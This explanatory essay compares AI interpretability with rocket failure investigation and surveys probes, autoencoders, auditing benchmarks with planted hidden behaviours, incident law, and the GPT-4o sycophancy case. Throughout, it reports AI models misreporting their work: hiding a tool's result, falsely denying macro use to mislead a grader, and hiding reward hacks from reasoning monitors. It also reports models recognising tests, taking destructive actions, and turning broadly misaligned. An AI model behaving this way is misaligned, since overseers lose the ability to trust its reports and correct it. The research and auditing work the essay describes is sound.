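The autoencoder learns many directions, often many thousands. Developers train it to reproduce the original vector closely while giving nearly every feature a strength of zero. For example, suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0, 1) and a strength of 2, and another has the direction (0, 1, 1) and a strength of 3. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives (2, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 3) = (2, 3, 5).

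Someone then has to label each feature with the concept it represents, usually after reading the passages where it is strongest. If the first feature is strong in passages about medicine and the second is strong in passages where a user suggests an answer, the vector (2, 3, 5) becomes much easier to interpret. But the labels are guesses, and the autoencoder may have no feature for the concept an investigator needs.

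The third method traces which features led to a particular output. Investigators estimate each feature's contribution roughly as:

contribution ≈ feature's strength × change in the output's score per unit of strength

Investigators can also estimate how much earlier features affect later ones, and use the estimates to draw a diagram of the route from input to output. These estimates assume that the effect of a small change to a feature predicts the effect of a large one, so a careful investigator checks them by switching off the most important features and running the model again.

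Researchers at Anthropic used such a diagram to study a calculation by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how they gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

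The log shows that the answer and the tool's result differ, but not how the model arrived at 491. In the diagram, features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, before it used the tool. When it wrote the answer, those features had more influence than the one for the tool's 92. So the model had calculated the answer itself and relied on that instead of the tool's result.

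### Putting activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which builds on earlier work of this kind, describes a model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Its developers trained it on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations. They then tested it on harder tasks, including finding a secret word that another model had learned to hide.

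An activation oracle gives its answer without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate that confidence, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. When investigators could list the possible secret words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each word on the list. This method is less useful after an unexpected failure, because investigators may not have thought of the right answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report a concept even though it may be present in the activations, so a negative answer is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

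The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, does not need questions with known answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average vector)

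A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well and still contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a mistake can still help the reconstruction because it points to the right subject. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones.

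Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to recover facts known to be in the text. Recovery improved with training, though on one test it rose only from 83% to 86%. False claims about the text were common in the descriptions, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

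Another check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description suggested that it was going to use the word "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted the difference between the two descriptions back into activations, and added it to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

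They also used the descriptions to look for signs that the model had recognised a situation as a test, even when its written reasoning didn't mention it. They had no known answers to check these signs against, so they compared how often the signs appeared in tests and in ordinary use. The signs were more common in tests. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

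### Saved weights, training data and reward records

Activations can show that a model tends to go along with users' numbers, but investigators need records from training to learn how it came to do so. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a developer has 65 checkpoints, and a fault is absent from the first and present in the last. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range, and repeat. Six tests are enough to find the interval in which the fault appeared. This works only if the fault did not come and go.

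The developer can then examine the training data from that interval. Anthropic found one fault in the training data after early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In all five such conversations that researchers examined, the descriptions of the activations referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and often before the question contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. In NASA's terms, these examples would be an intermediate cause, and the root cause would be whatever allowed them into the training data.

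Reward records show which answers earned high scores during training, and therefore which habits training strengthened. In one training run, Anthropic told another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader. Reward records could show whether similar false statements had earned high scores before. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that test logs include the grader's instructions, inputs and decisions. The same information would be useful in training records.

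Even with complete records, it can be hard to find which change caused a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. An update with ten changes has 45 possible pairs, and testing a pair properly may mean repeating part of the training.

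### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

Developers could in principle store every activation as it occurs, but this would take an enormous amount of space. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and at each layer it represents a token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes each:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would produce 131 gigabytes of activations. The text would take up less than 1 megabyte. By comparison, all the measurements from the Ares I-X test flight would have filled less than 9 gigabytes. A company with a million such conversations a day would have to store 131 million gigabytes daily. These figures count only one vector per layer, and a model also computes many other intermediate numbers.

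Developers can later recompute the activations from any conversation the model has had, using the text and one saved copy of the weights. A model of this shape would have around 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes, about as much space as the activations from a single long conversation.

To replay a conversation, an investigator loads the same weights and feeds in the exact text, including hidden instructions, tool results and everything the model wrote. Models normally choose each word partly at random, but a replay reuses the words already chosen. As the model processes the text again, the investigator records whichever activations seem useful. On a server with several current AI chips, this would probably take less than a minute for the 100,000-token conversation.

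An AI developer can build a probe a year after a failure and apply it to the original conversation. Rocket engineers can't take new measurements of a past flight, so if Challenger's booster joint had no pressure sensor, they could never find out what the pressure there had been. An AI developer can also change one detail of the conversation and run the model again. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the user had mentioned vodka, which might have prompted the switch. Anthropic's researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

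Missing context is probably the most common obstacle to an accurate replay. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or used a memory file that it later overwrote. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that manipulated text may exist only briefly, before or during an agent's run, and recommends keeping a tamper-resistant record of changes to an agent's memory. Hidden reasoning is also part of the context, so if a developer keeps only a summary of it, the recomputed activations will differ from the originals.

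Software changes can have the same effect. A new version of the scaffolding might arrange the same messages differently or cut off a long document at another point. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend giving investigators of serious incidents access to the same model version and runtime environment.

Even with identical text and software, the numbers may not match exactly, because computers round them. In a common two-byte format, whole numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. Chips often add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling, so small discrepancies are normal, even though most systems use more precise formats for long sums.

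These differences usually matter little when the text is fixed. A probe's score might change from 1.10 to 1.09. They matter more if an investigator has the model generate its answer again. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Some models also send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and a small difference can occasionally change which ones.

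If the developer has deleted the weights, engineers cannot replay the failure. A newer version of the model may have the same fault, but testing it can only show what might have happened in the original, as with the second Mars lander that Lockheed Martin had on the ground.

Replay also covers only the model. If an agent deleted a customer's files, the log contains the tool's responses only to the actions the agent took. Testing other actions requires a copy of the customer's system as it was at the time.

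### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies will have to keep these logs for at least six months, but the Act does not require anyone to store activations. Most of the logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that extends the deadlines took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

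A separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which would also have companies that sign it report the chain of events, as far as they can reconstruct it, and analyse the root cause. This would be much closer to a rocket investigation than a simple notification is, but companies could do it properly only if they had kept the evidence.

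California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

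California's reporting form has to cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer can supply all of this without attaching a log or identifying a cause. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised and combined information.

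The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. California said the hack of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

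In November 2026, California officials recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, so SB 53's original reporting rules still apply.

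## AI failures investigated with and without access to the model's internals

To find out how much a model's internals help investigators, researchers can train a fault into a model, hide it from a group of auditors, and see who finds it. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know whether each auditor's answer is right, which nobody can know as surely after a real accident.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues described an auditing exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had learned to earn high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, seeing only a model's inputs and outputs (black-box access)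 was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Four teams are too few to show which kind of evidence matters most, and researchers can't repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. The auditors also had a different job from rocket investigators, who know that the rocket exploded and look for the cause. The auditors first had to discover what was wrong with the model.

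### Fifty-six models with hidden faults

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that they could run thousands of times. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. One copy flattered users, another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected.

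The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models readily revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method.

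The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set-up, for 896 runs per set-up. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an agent that always included flattery among them would get credit for every model whose hidden behaviour was flattery.

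| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside a conversation, with a helper model writing the text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| The model has to continue an answer whose opening words a helper model chose | No | 51.6% |
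| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change how it behaves. The agent also tried sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a second kind of steering, and the logit lens, which shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. None of these tools did as well as the three that used a helper model.

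Whether access to internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, when it had one of the five internal tools as well as ordinary chat.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
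| Conversations demonstrating it | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

These changes nearly cancel out, so the internal tools made almost no difference on average. That average somewhat understates how much most of them helped, because honesty steering alone lowered the success rate by 13 points. The other four must have raised it by about 3 points on average.

Honesty steering did so badly partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on false leads. The Petri transcripts also hindered the agents. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat, and they missed some behaviours that the chat-only agents found.

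In one case, a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. A model trained on documents had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. When the agent could only chat with the model, it discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw active features connected with regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper model chose the opening words of the answers.

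Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent guessed what to test. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

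An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the specific trick.

AuditBench is only weak evidence that activations lack useful information. The best black-box tools used a second model to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle instead used activations from 50 general prompts. If a model favours Russia only in policy discussions, general prompts may never activate the relevant features.

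The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers would most want help from internals when a model hides its faults well, but these tools helped very little in that case.

### Models that don't explain themselves

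Questioning a model may reveal its fault, which leaves little for interpretability to add. *Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark that controls for this. Some of its models give a faithful explanation of their behaviour, others give a false one, and others give none. Each method that uses a model's internals is compared with a black-box method that has the same budget and the same record of the model's answers.

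When the model's explanations were faithful, asking it worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of a computation contributes to the output, stood out among the internal methods. If an evaluation doesn't separate these cases, an interpretability tool may get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by asking better questions.

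*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted medical biases concerning race, gender or age. An auditing agent had 15 turns to find each bias, and viewing an internal tool's output used two of them. The agent's success without internal tools correlated strongly with how often the model's responses stated the bias (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). Auditing without internal tools is therefore likely to be weakest when a bias affects a model's decisions but never appears in its explanations.

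Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences, outperformed agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The technology site Noqta puts their success rate at 12 to 15%, compared with less than 3% for the others.

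All these results come from faults that researchers planted with narrow extra training. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a planted fault may be easier to find in the activations than one that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Investigations of real failures are fewer and less controlled, but they don't have this problem.

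### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses the company's training and testing of the model to explain why the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, and describes no evidence from the model's activations. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward flattery because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

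Two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9 respectively. Each change moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user feedback.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% (one change) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
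| 40% (both changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With either change alone, training still favours the honest answer. With both, it favours the flattering one.

OpenAI was more definite about why it had released the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Under NASA's rules, these organisational factors would be closer to a root cause than the reward signal. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

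OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it didn't need to find the cause first. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version had none of the update's changes, so restoring it could not show which of them had caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the user-feedback signal, or without some other change, and measure the flattery again. OpenAI described no such experiment in its account and called its explanation an "early assessment".

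Activations might have helped OpenAI work out how the changes interacted. But the company could have caught the problem without them, for example by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. It later said it would add evaluations for flattery to its release process.

### Bad advice that spread to other subjects

OpenAI's researchers used the model's internals much more in their work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer behaves badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect after training GPT-4o on code with security holes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for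 quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The training data contained nothing about robbing banks, so reading it would not have explained the answer. The researchers looked for an explanation in four steps:

1. They recorded GPT-4o's activations on 44 test questions before and after the bad training.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.
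3. They steered the original model toward each of these features to see which ones made it misbehave. This left ten, and they checked that steering the misaligned models away from those ten reduced the misbehaviour.
4. They read the passages in which each of the ten was strongest.

The most powerful feature was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they added it to the original GPT-4o's activations, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comic villain. When they subtracted it from misaligned models, the misbehaviour largely stopped. These results are evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour, which a probe's score is not.

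The researchers think a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Training it to give bad car advice would then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, and those characters also have other bad habits. This would explain why the misbehaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. But the researchers also found that different kinds of bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced those mixtures.

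Investigators could have found some evidence for the explanation without access to activations. The researchers also rewarded o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers, and it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character. Reading this would have given investigators a good hypothesis, but steering was a more direct way to test it.

The toxic-persona feature also gave an early warning. In one experiment, the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the mixtures with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A behavioural test with many more questions might have found rare bad answers sooner, and the researchers already knew which feature to watch. Even so,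 this is some of the best evidence that a measurement inside a model can reveal a fault before ordinary tests do.

The researchers also tried to repair a model misaligned by insecure code by retraining it on better data. After only 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The repair did not depend on the toxic-persona feature, so anyone who suspected the training data could have tried it.

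In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with published weights. By steering individual features, they made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This extends the explanation back to the original training text. To confirm it, someone would need to train a model without such stories and see whether bad advice still spread to other subjects.

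Wang and colleagues described their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily, and had copies of the model from just before and just after a short period of training. In AuditBench, the agent had to find an unknown fault and had no earlier copy to compare. These differences may be a large part of why sparse autoencoders were so much more useful to Wang and colleagues.

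The researchers also tried a version that required less prior knowledge. Without using the 44 test questions, they looked only at which features became more active on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were among the top 100. A careful investigator who read through all 100 might well become suspicious, but would still need a way to tell which ones affected the model's behaviour.

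### Interpretability before a model's release

Some developers now use these methods on new models and publish the results in system cards, the documents that report a model's testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the tools Anthropic used, including activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and diagrams of how features influence one another.

Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to an Anthropic passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This finding, from analysis by Anthropic's staff and outsiders, complicated an earlier result in which Opus 4.6 was less likely than the previous model to say it was being tested. The earlier result had seemed encouraging because good behaviour in a test means less if the model knows it is a test.

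According to Noqta, natural language autoencoders showed signs of unspoken test awareness on about 16% of tests involving destructive coding actions and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The autoencoders' descriptions contain many errors, but errors that were equally common in tests and real conversations couldn't produce such a large difference.

Anthropic also ran behavioural tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. This checks more directly whether test awareness affects behaviour, because a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test should then behave worse. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that test awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and say so less.

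Activations also helped in investigating an early version of Opus 4.6 that switched languages. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that descriptions of the activations suggested a cause, and a search of the training data turned up the partly translated examples. Neither would have been as useful alone. Searching for mismatched languages is easy once somebody thinks of doing it. Retraining the model without those examples would decisively test whether they caused the switching.

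Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes a more serious problem, in which the models sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. If the model had not recognised the actions as forbidden, training it on more examples of forbidden actions might have been enough to fix the problem. Since it apparently did, the developers need to find out why that recognition failed to stop it, perhaps starting with whether training had rewarded finishing the task by any means.

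Behaviour remains the main evidence in this kind of testing. In Anthropic's broadest check of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, an automated investigator tried about 1,150 scenarios in 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of that model's system card.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also damage their evidence while trying to improve a model. In October 2026, Google described an experiment in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to its written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The experiment was a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google released.

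During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model had produced 1,000 hacks at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26%. The hacks it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking-related words fell much more sharply than that, so the model was probably also saying less about the hacks it still mentioned.

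Google detected the change by comparing the reasoning with the finished solutions, which did not require activations. In a similar run, Google hid the model's reasoning so that the penalty could no longer act on it directly, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, though it compares only two runs. It also supports the obvious fix of keeping the reasoning hidden from whatever scores the model. Google gave the experiment as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

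The loss may be hard to notice if a developer doesn't know how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

Training may similarly make activations less reliable as evidence. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, the model could learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. They would then need a second measurement that wasn't used in training to find out whether the deception had stopped.

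## Where the comparison between rockets and AI holds and where it breaks

The best-known argument for observing the inside of AI models is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traces many of the risks of AI to developers not understanding how their own models work. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and developers mostly find out what those numbers do by trying the model.

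One of Amodei's main concerns is deception, because a model that had learned to mislead people could also mislead its testers. He compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He is also concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

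Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that developers could use to find a problem in a model, correct it with more training, and check the result. In the essay, he says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years, but fears that extremely capable AI might arrive sooner.

With 2027 a few weeks away, published results are well short of that goal. In AuditBench, only 22% of audits succeeded on the models that best concealed their faults, and internal tools barely helped. The auditor was an agent running on a small model, so a skilled human team might do better. But Anthropic's own reports on new models still rely mainly on behavioural tests.

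### Repairs without a diagnosis

The first premise of the argument, that engineers correct a design by finding the causes of its failures, is weaker for AI than for rockets. Developers can often remove a fault by training the model further, without understanding the cause, and rocket engineers have no equivalent method. For example, OpenAI's researchers repaired a misaligned model by retraining it on secure code, without relying on anything they had found inside it.

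Developers usually judge a repair to an AI model by whether it fixes the behaviour they set out to change. Suppose a chatbot praises bad business plans, and its developers train it on a thousand examples of honest criticism of business plans. If the chatbot had learned a general habit of agreeing with users, it might now criticise business plans but still agree with a patient who proposes a dangerous dose. Developers who knew the cause would know to check its answers to medical questions as well as its reviews of business plans.

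Finding the cause of a failure also doesn't guarantee that engineers can fix it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, write that reading an AI's thoughts "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking" (*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They support interpretability research and would like someone to spend a billion dollars on it, but they guess that the field has come only between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go.

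Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case where seeing a fault did lead to a fix. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small version of Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. Some of the most active parts of the model usually responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

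This resembles a good rocket investigation, in which engineers use a reading to form a hypothesis and then test it. But the AI investigation found only a proximate cause and did not explain why training had left the model prone to confuse decimals with dates. Permanently suppressing the model's date activations would probably make it worse at answering questions about dates. To repair the model properly, developers would need to teach it when each interpretation applies.

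### When behaviour is ambiguous

The second premise, that outward behaviour is often consistent with several causes, holds at least as well for AI as for rockets. Unlike a faulty valve, a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that this is a serious problem for behavioural tests. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he objects that people who point out the flaws of such tests often assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that, without a major breakthrough, neither approach will provide them for AI far more capable than people.

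Nanda first presented the post as a rebuttal of Amodei, then added a correction because Amodei's essay does not explicitly claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. The distinction between a reliable way and the only reliable way also matters in the argument from rockets, because developers can study a model by running many experiments on its inputs and outputs.

They can copy a model, replay a conversation with one detail changed, and do this thousands of times. Rocket engineers would need a new rocket each time. Nanda suggests several experiments that take advantage of this:

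- asking many copies of a model the same questions, without letting them coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies
- editing a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not in a test
- training a copy to be more truthful, or to hold a misleading belief, and seeing what it reveals
- setting up situations that tempt the model to show what it would do if nobody were watching.

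The main reason to doubt the "only" in the conclusion is that developers can copy a model cheaply. If a model misbehaves at random in one conversation in 10,000, developers who run 30,000 test conversations have about a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. They can then compare the conversations where the model misbehaved with similar ones where it didn't.

But this calculation fails if the misbehaviour depends on something the tests leave out. A model that misbehaves only when it classifies its situation as not a test might pass all 30,000. A reply to Nanda's post on the forum LessWrong makes the general point that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same results in every test. The two models must differ on some input, or the second would not be dangerous, but developers may never try that input before it comes up in use.

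Another reply to the post suggests that behavioural tests may look better in research than they will in practice. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into the models they build with planted faults. A commercial model might therefore be better at giving reassuring answers, which would make its activations more informative by comparison. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference.

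Copying also helps interpretability, because researchers can change an activation and see what happens. Neuroscientists would love to do the same with every cell in a brain. But one neuroscientist who replied to Nanda doubts that easier access would solve the field's basic problems, and expects interpretability to face similar ones. Researchers can run any number of experiments and still not know which ones would explain what they see.

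### Readings without units

The third premise, that measurements from inside the system can separate the possible causes of a failure, depends on knowing what the measurements mean. The maker of a pressure sensor can test it against known pressures before the flight, and the Saturn engineers could also check some channels during flight. But a feature in an AI model has only the label that someone gave it after looking at examples.

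Such labels can be badly wrong. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, collects several cases. In 2021, researchers found that one unit in BERT, an early language model, responded most strongly to sentences that shared a clear pattern. When they switched to a different collection of text, the unit responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences, as if a sensor had measured pressure on one flight and temperature on the next.

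A method can also produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers in 2020 replaced the values in some of a model's layers with random numbers and found that the maps barely changed. The maps therefore could not have depended much on what those layers had learned.

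Developers can partly calibrate their tools by planting a fault and checking whether the tool finds it, or by strengthening a feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the feature's label. Wang and colleagues ran the second test on the "toxic persona" feature, so their evidence is much better than a label alone. But developers can't calibrate a tool for a concept nobody has thought of, and a tool that finds a planted fault may miss one that developed naturally.

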